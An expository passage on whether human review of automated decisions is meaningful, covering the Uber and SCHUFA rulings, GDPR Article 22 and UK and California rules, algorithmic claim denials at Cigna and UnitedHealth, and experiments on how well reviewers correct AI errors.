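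The same court gave two other rulings that day, one on Uber and one on its competitor Ola. Drivers, supported by a British union, wanted to know how the companies' algorithms assigned rides, set prices and estimated the probability of fraud. The court granted most of their requests and ordered the companies to disclose the factors the algorithms considered and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies could not use trade secrets to justify withholding everything. In October 2023, a court found that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

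Metikoš welcomes the duty to explain but objects that the court limited it to solely automated decisions. Under this reading, a driver gets no explanation if a human formally decides but relies mostly on an algorithm. The GDPR's text is ambiguous, and Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020. The objection is strong because the driver still needs an explanation even when a human has signed the decision. The narrow reading also gives companies another reason to add a human signature.

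### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch Data Protection Authority separately fined Uber €824,990,000 on 17 August 2026. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority.

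Uber is appealing. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that a human reviewed those cases before any permanent removal, and that it never automated permanent removals. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions and other years, so it doesn't show how many drivers the case concerns. The regulator says it calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover.

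The dispute over temporary suspensions matters for other companies because many let software act at once and have a human check the case later. This is often sensible when fraud is under way, but a suspended driver earns nothing through the app from the first minute. If the courts agree that the suspension is itself a significant decision, a human review the next day would not take it outside Article 22. The company would then need one of the three grounds for the suspension, and the later review would count only as a safeguard.

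The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 22, compared with 3% for breaking the AI Act's oversight duties. This fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far. The case doesn't settle how much a reviewer must do, because the regulator found that there was no reviewer. A Dutch collective action, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, may come closer to settling that question. In it, a foundation relies on Article 22 to challenge how Uber uses drivers' data to set their pay and assign rides.

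### When a score is itself the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the human worked for a different company from the one that ran the algorithm. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

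The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 that it could, if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. The score therefore affected applicants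 significantly even though the bank sent the refusal.

The court was also worried about a gap in protection that would leave applicants unable to find out how their scores were calculated. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring. The bank couldn't explain it either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

According to a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023), it is less clear than the court suggests that a score is a decision, and the court relied heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description. The court's reading serves the purpose of Article 22 better, though in ordinary language SCHUFA makes a prediction and the bank decides what to do about it. Without that reading, a lender could avoid Article 22 by buying its scores from another company and having an employee apply them.

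In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court asked what the reviewers had done, whereas the CJEU considered how closely the outcomes followed the score. An auditor can measure the latter without watching anyone work. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain score, the score probably plays the "determining role" that the judgment describes. Under the court's reasoning, it would matter little if the bank's staff had examined each file and the score was right, because the question is how much the score affects the applicant, and an accurate score can affect her as much as a bad one.

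The judgment gives no percentage, however, so a bank that refuses 60 of those 100 applicants can't tell from it whether the score still counts as a decision. The court also stressed that three parties were involved, so a bank that calculates its own scores could argue that the reasoning about a gap in protection doesn't apply to it. The risk is more obvious for the supermarket that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If its recruiters never interview anyone below the top 200, the software company's ranking may itself be an automated decision about everyone ranked lower.

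Credit scoring remains legal after the ruling, but SCHUFA needs one of the three grounds in Article 22, such as a national law with proper safeguards. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's law was good enough, since the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The ruling also alarmed public offices that had never thought of their risk scores as decisions. In the Netherlands, the state secretaries of finance came to doubt whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful.

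### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital law. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 came from the same package but did not change Article 22. The separate data protection bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026, so the original wording still applies.

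The proposal would turn the prohibition into a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three grounds would stay, but the contract ground would become easier to use. At present, a regulator can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan contract if a clerk could make the decision instead. The proposal would let a lender rely on this ground even then.

Such a change would weaken the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because lenders could automate openly, but it would also remove one reason to employ reviewers who actually assess applications. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, but only those who knew about it and used it would benefit. The proposal doesn't define meaningful human involvement, so the guidelines and the case law would still determine which decisions Article 22 covers.

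### Britain's definition

Britain kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, and has since gone further than the Commission proposes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions solely by automated means on most lawful grounds, as long as they inform the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

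Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. This helps in challenging employers who claim that an automated ranking merely assisted a human decision. But the Act doesn't define meaningful involvement. A minister can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement do or don't count, which could replace the general standard with a fixed rule without a new Act of Parliament.

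Until then, most of the detail must come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. Its earlier guidance on AI expected reviewers to play an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and consider other factors as well as the system's input. The ICO has since drafted guidance on the new Act, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK ICO Opens AI Decision-Making Consultation* (2026).

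The ICO's work on recruitment shows that employers' own classification of their decisions is unreliable. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those that automate recruitment are likely making solely automated decisions. Employers often didn't realise this, so they weren't providing the safeguards that applicants were entitled to. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that misunderstanding may be as common as deliberate evasion. An employer that sees its software as a filter and the interview as the decision may not consider whether the software alone rejected the applicants it didn't interview.

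### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has written a more exact test. Its regulations on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties. Significant decisions include those on loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. The regulations apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a human must do or have three things:

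- know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The first and third conditions closely resemble the competence and authority in the European guidelines. The second makes California's text more demanding than Britain's statute, because it describes work the reviewer must do on each case. The clerk who spends 30 seconds confirming a loan refusal would fail if she looked only at the score, but she might pass if she also opened the applicant's file. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, even though very short reviews at American health insurers have led to lawsuits.

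California's test also has a gap that SCHUFA partly closes in Europe. If recruiters understand the rankings, consider some other information and have the power to disagree, the employer can argue that the regulations don't cover its tool, even if the recruiters follow the ranking nearly every time. An earlier draft would have covered technology that substantially facilitates a human's decision, but the regulator narrowed it after businesses objected. Companies therefore don't have to send notices about every spreadsheet, but the narrower version also excludes many of the tools that influence decisions most.

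The classification matters less in California than in the EU. A business that uses the technology without human involvement doesn't need a special legal ground, but it must notify people beforehand, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. One exception to the opt-out applies when the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulator and the state's attorney general can seek penalties, but a rejected applicant can't sue under these regulations. The Uber drivers, by contrast, took their claims to court, which is how the evidence about the reviewers in Kraków came out.

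### The Joint Committee's report

In its report on AI, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output (quoted and summarised in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*).

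Independence from the output is a stricter requirement than authority or competence. A recruiter who sees a score of 35 before opening an application may read it less generously, however well trained she is. One remedy is to have her write down her own view before she sees the score. This would leave a record of every disagreement, but it would take about as long as deciding without the software, so employers would probably accept it only for a sample of cases or the most serious decisions.

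Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their judgment in the time available. He also argues that focusing on the reviewer can obscure the person whom the decision concerns. She may not know that AI influenced it, and a general description of the system may not help her understand what happened in her own case. The Uber ruling supports him, since the court judged the review symbolic partly because there had been no contact with the drivers.

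The committee also recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent statutory body to oversee AI. At least 13 British regulators have responsibilities involving AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The committee's findings don't bind the courts or the ICO, though either could consider them when deciding what "meaningful" requires. Governments normally answer such reports within two months, in this case by mid-November, but no response appears to have been published by early December.

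## Health insurers: doctors' review of algorithmic denials

In many US states, an insurer may refuse a claim on medical grounds only after one of its doctors, known as a medical director, has reviewed it. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect this doctor to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use medical expertise. In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse care as medically unnecessary, but the rule does not specify how that person must reach the decision.

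In early 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, refused more than 300,000 claims in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in March 2023. Cigna disputes the figure. Patients are also suing UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how long elderly people will need care after leaving hospital.

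### How PxDx worked

Refusing a claim used to cost an insurer up to a few hundred dollars in staff time, because a nurse screened it before a medical director reviewed it. Paying for a cheap test cost less than refusing it. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings, avoided this expense with a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses that justify each one. Cigna called the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

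Cigna's software compares the procedure on a doctor's bill with the diagnosis. Cigna pays automatically if they match; otherwise the software sends the claim to a medical director for denial. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Two others complained that the claims arrived without basic information such as the patient's gender.

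At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. If the doctors had spent five minutes on each, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or more than 70 people working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. Muney said reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and add to the cost of medicine.

For at least some tests, PxDx replaced automatic payment rather than careful review. Until 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs. The doctor's signature allowed Cigna to refuse claims that had previously been too small to be worth contesting.

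Patients could appeal, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test. *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, a commentary in the trade publication RACmonitor, calls his case a poor example, though its author has little doubt that insurers deny claims they should pay.

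### Cigna's answer

Cigna says PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. The check happens after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code, and doctors in Cigna's network shouldn't bill the patient for a refused service. Cigna adds that the savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

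Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, the system checked about five million claims in those two months. Paying the other 94% quickly helps doctors and patients, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone looked at the denials. The 1.2-second figure applies only to the denials.

Cigna also says PxDx involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, only "simple sorting technology". PxDx is far simpler than a language model, but a procedure that compares two codes and sorts claims by the result is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted that it had used the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

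People wrote the coverage policies. Software did the matching, paid the claims that passed and selected those to refuse, and people signed the denials. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which includes statements by both sides in the lawsuit, Cigna says its medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. Even on this account, the doctor apparently decided from the claim and the policy, without the patient's medical records.

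Cigna's best defence is that the patient's records often wouldn't change the decision. If a policy covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists none of them, a doctor has little to judge. But the records might show a qualifying diagnosis that the billing office left out, or a good reason to make an exception. Cigna leaves the patient's own doctor to discover this and resubmit the claim. That may be a reasonable way to process small bills, but it is hard to call it a medical director's decision about a patient.

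### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Patients sued in California in 2023, and Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because doctors operated the system. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, rejected this argument. The judge held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with the policy's plain language. He added that, according to the allegations, doctors spend 1.2 seconds on a request and so can't even oversee the algorithm.

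This is close to the European test of meaningful human involvement, though the judge derived it from an insurance policy and California's rule on licensed physicians. He didn't say how much review would be enough. He had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked as ProPublica described.

Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that the system had handled their bills. Cigna produced a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generates a particular letter and that these three hadn't received one, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes proving that an algorithm was involved as a common difficulty in such lawsuits.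 The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the benefits themselves, because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs planned to ask in October for permission to represent everyone whose claims PxDx had denied, and written arguments on that request were to continue until March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

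### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's tool, nH Predict, is used for more serious decisions than Cigna's. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how long the patient will need care after a hospital stay, for instance in a nursing facility that provides rehabilitation. It then produces a target discharge date. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans.

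The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. His insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of the insurance industry.

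The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and that its predictions were unrealistic. They also allege that the company knew 90% of the predictions were wrong and still restricted employees from departing from them (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The claim about employees comes from an investigation by the health news site STAT. Internal documents reportedly set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, which is less than five hours for a 20-day projection (InsuranceNewsNet, *Minnesota judge*). The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined and fired staff who didn't follow the model (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*).

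If this is true, the reviewers were qualified to disagree with the tool but had little freedom to do so. A nurse who thought a patient needed another week would have risked her job by saying so. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Lokken was injured, that someone appealed on his behalf and that his later care wasn't covered, but it denies the central allegations.

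The strongest finding so far comes from an October 2024 US Senate report. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the report confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs nH Predict, in 2019. This finding doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong, or that nH Predict caused the increase, since naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures.

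### Where the 90% error rate comes from

Potter explains that the 90% figure is the share of denials that were reversed among patients who appealed, and that only about 0.2% of patients did. It is therefore not a measurement of the tool's accuracy. At those rates, out of 100,000 denials, patients would appeal 200 and win 180, and the other 99,800 would stand without being reconsidered.

Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, or a doctor willing to write a letter, so 90% may greatly overstate how often the denials are wrong. For some groups it could be an underestimate, because a very sick patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case but be unable to pursue it. A reversal also doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake. The patient may have sent new records or become sicker, or the insurer may have found it cheaper to give in.

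This is also a poor measure of nH Predict's error rate because appeals only concern patients whose coverage the insurer ended. They leave out every case in which the tool projected enough days, so a tool could be right about most patients and still have most of its contested denials reversed.

The high reversal rate is still a warning. In Medicare Advantage as a whole, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, according to Potter. Insurers therefore reversed nearly a tenth of all denials, even though most were never appealed. To estimate the real error rate, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

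### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The case survives because UnitedHealth promised customers in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed several legal claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken this promise. If UnitedHealth had promised only "appropriate review", the plaintiffs would have had a much harder case.

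UnitedHealth then asked the court to deal first with a narrower question, whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to produce documents about its practices more generally. These include documents on how the tool works and whether UnitedHealth designed it to replace doctors' decisions, evaluation and pay records for the staff who recommend care, and its internal AI Review Board's files on nH Predict. UnitedHealth must also name the board's members.

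These documents could show whether reviewers were free to disagree with the tool, which a denial letter can't reveal. But UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data or underlying medical guidelines, because the court didn't consider them relevant to the claim that UnitedHealth broke its promise about who makes coverage decisions. The case may therefore establish what part doctors played without settling how accurate the tool is.

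The court has not decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and as of September 2026 it hadn't allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients. That month the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on a doctrine that protects rates approved by a regulator, and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs had objected that the company raised the defence more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

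### State laws since PxDx

California tightened its rule with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Software may no longer deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision and consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, as applicable, clinical history. The software also may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, which would matter for a tool like nH Predict.

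SB 1120 specifies who must sign a denial and part of what that reviewer must consider. A medical director who denied a claim after seeing only billing codes would probably violate the law, though an insurer could argue that a full history isn't "applicable" to a vitamin D test. The law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't regulate how insurers pay reviewers. State regulators can inspect the software and the insurer's written policies on overseeing it.

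Other states word their rules differently. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" and lets its insurance commissioner audit their use at any time. Even under a word as strict as "partly", an insurer can say that its software only gave advice. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. An auditor can check more easily whether the director opened each file separately than whether the judgment was independent. Maryland requires insurers to tell the regulator whether they used AI in adverse decisions, information the three Cigna plaintiffs lacked. None of these laws sets a minimum review time.

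State laws also do not cover many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans in which employers pay workers' claims themselves, and it overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California.

### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In February 2024, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, explained that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end a patient's coverage based on the prediction alone.

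These rules specify who reviews a denial and much of what the insurer must consider, but not how long the reviewer takes. CMS can audit an insurer's files to check whether they contain the clinical notes and the name of a qualified reviewer, but it would have more trouble proving that the reviewer simply accepted the predicted date. A target like the one STAT reported would be better evidence, because it would show what the insurer expected of its reviewers before they reviewed any patient's case.

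CMS has also brought AI review into traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), which began in six states in January 2026. Traditional Medicare seldom requires prior approval. Potter puts the number of prior approval reviews at fewer than 400,000 in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In the pilot, technology companies use AI to help check requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and certain knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may deny a request, and the clinician must apply Medicare's existing coverage criteria.

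WISeR differs most from the other rules in how it pays for the review. A company earns a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for a service, adjusted for the quality of the company's work. If the share were 10%, stopping a $10,000 operation would earn the company $1,000, and approving it would earn nothing. A flat fee would give the company little motive to look for waste. But the company also employs or hires the clinicians who must confirm its refusals, so earning a share of the savings gives it a financial reason to prefer clinicians who rarely disagree with its software. CMS can audit the decisions and lower payments for poor quality, so the quality of those audits matters more than the clinician's signature.

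Auditors could find another system like Cigna's PxDx without a legal minimum review time. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had cleared, and reporters used such figures to expose PxDx. A regulator could demand the same figures from every insurer, along with software logs showing whether the reviewer opened the patient's records. Auditors could then identify a doctor who denies 60,000 claims a month, but not one who opens every file and then accepts whatever the software recommends.

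## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct AI errors

A reviewer may have the training, authority and time that the law requires and still not notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have studied how well people catch these errors in courts, police work and simulated hiring, and most recently among programmers who supervise AI agents. The results are mostly discouraging. People often accept wrong outputs, and many of the outputs they overrule are correct. Review has helped mainly where the person was better at the task than the software.

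### Green's review of oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another fourteen stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to judge when an algorithm's output is wrong, which most people cannot do.

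Automation bias is part of the problem. It leads reviewers to miss issues when the system raises no alert (errors of omission) and to follow the system's advice even when other evidence contradicts it (errors of commission). For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), links the bias to a system's past reliability. If that is right, the bias should get worse as AI improves, because reviewers see fewer mistakes.

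People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct recommendations. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. It is hard to prove that any one of these detentions was wrong, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. But judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score, which is much harder to defend.

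Green also argues that oversight policies make faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. These scores predict whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect but relied on judges to use their discretion. If judges can't tell a bad score from a good one, that safeguard fails, but the tool remains approved. The vendor and the agency can also blame the judge or caseworker who followed the score.

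One of Green's examples complicates the argument. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and defended it by saying that its workers were willing to use their own discretion. It took an evaluation to show that this defence was at least partly right, by finding that the workers overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Green would require every agency to produce such evidence before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. The agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show that the planned oversight works, and it could start only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would stop agencies from adding a reviewer to a bad tool and calling it safe, but it would also delay good tools. Green accepts that algorithms can make more accurate predictions than officials, and where they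 do, people would keep receiving the officials' less accurate decisions while the agency waited for approval.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes to represent work. To represent borrowing, each received a small sum that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

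The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to see recommendations from a fair model, 477 to see those from a generic model, and 460 to work without AI. They told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid all participants according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

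The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one, though they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

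Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, meaning too little reliance on the software, rather than automation bias. They also conclude that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this, because personal preferences affected choices about as much with either AI as without one. The AI seems to have shifted everyone's choices slightly toward its recommendations without changing how biased people were.

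The experiment's design made it hard for oversight to succeed, because participants who resisted the discriminatory AI risked losing money. The generic models were more accurate than the fair ones (about 91% against 85%), and most participants would have earned more by following either type of model than they did from their own choices. A recruiter whose boss rewards quick, successful hires may be in a similar position, but the experiment can't show what people would do without that pressure.

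The participants also saw only the six facts that the AI had used, so they could only weigh those facts differently. A real recruiter can phone a referee or ask about a gap in a CV, and the Dutch regulator's guidance expects reviewers to consider such additional factors.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), which publicised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

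### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most oversight works.

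On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues express these differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by how widely individual results vary. The combination was 0.64 above people alone, conventionally a medium to large difference, and 0.23 below the better of the two, a small one.

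Which comparison is useful depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. The first applies to a hospital whose doctors currently work without AI, and it suggests that giving them AI will help. The second applies to a bank that could fully automate its decisions, because adding a reviewer might make them worse.

The average hides a large difference between two groups of experiments. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the better one. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone, by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns using the same procedure and an AI that was right 73% of the time in each task:

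| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. For example, someone who can recognise a sparrow will notice when the AI calls it a finch. But people who can barely tell a fake review from a real one still disagree with the AI, even though they have no basis for doing so.

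Current AI systems are far more capable than those in these experiments, so the accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. If the pattern has lasted, more tasks now belong in the second group, where the AI is better than the reviewer and review lowers accuracy. This is an extrapolation, and people may also have become better at working with AI since 2023.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI lowered performance when the task was to choose among fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. It appeared to help when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, but there were too few results to be confident of a gain. Most legal oversight duties concern choices among fixed options.

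Explanations of the AI's output and statements of its confidence made no significant difference on average. Yet regulators often expect such information to help reviewers, as Article 14 of the AI Act does. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, researchers similarly report that people in their own experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

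A better division of work might help more. In most of the experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then settled any disagreement. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three is too few to prove much.

A human reviewer may still be useful when the AI is more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues measured performance on the task itself, but a law may require a reviewer for other reasons, such as letting an applicant explain her circumstances to a person with the power to help.

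### How accurate a reviewer has to be

A reviewer improves the results only if she fixes more errors than she introduces. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer fixes a share *d* of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. The final error rate is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the correct outputs she spoils.

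Take software that is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer who fixes 40% of its errors. If she wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs, the error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. If she wrongly overrides only 1%, it falls to 3.95%. For 10,000 loan applications, the figures are:

| | *f* = 3% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors fixed | 200 | 200 |
| AI errors missed | 300 | 300 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 285 | 95 |
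| Final errors | 585 | 395 |
| Total overrides | 485 | 295 |

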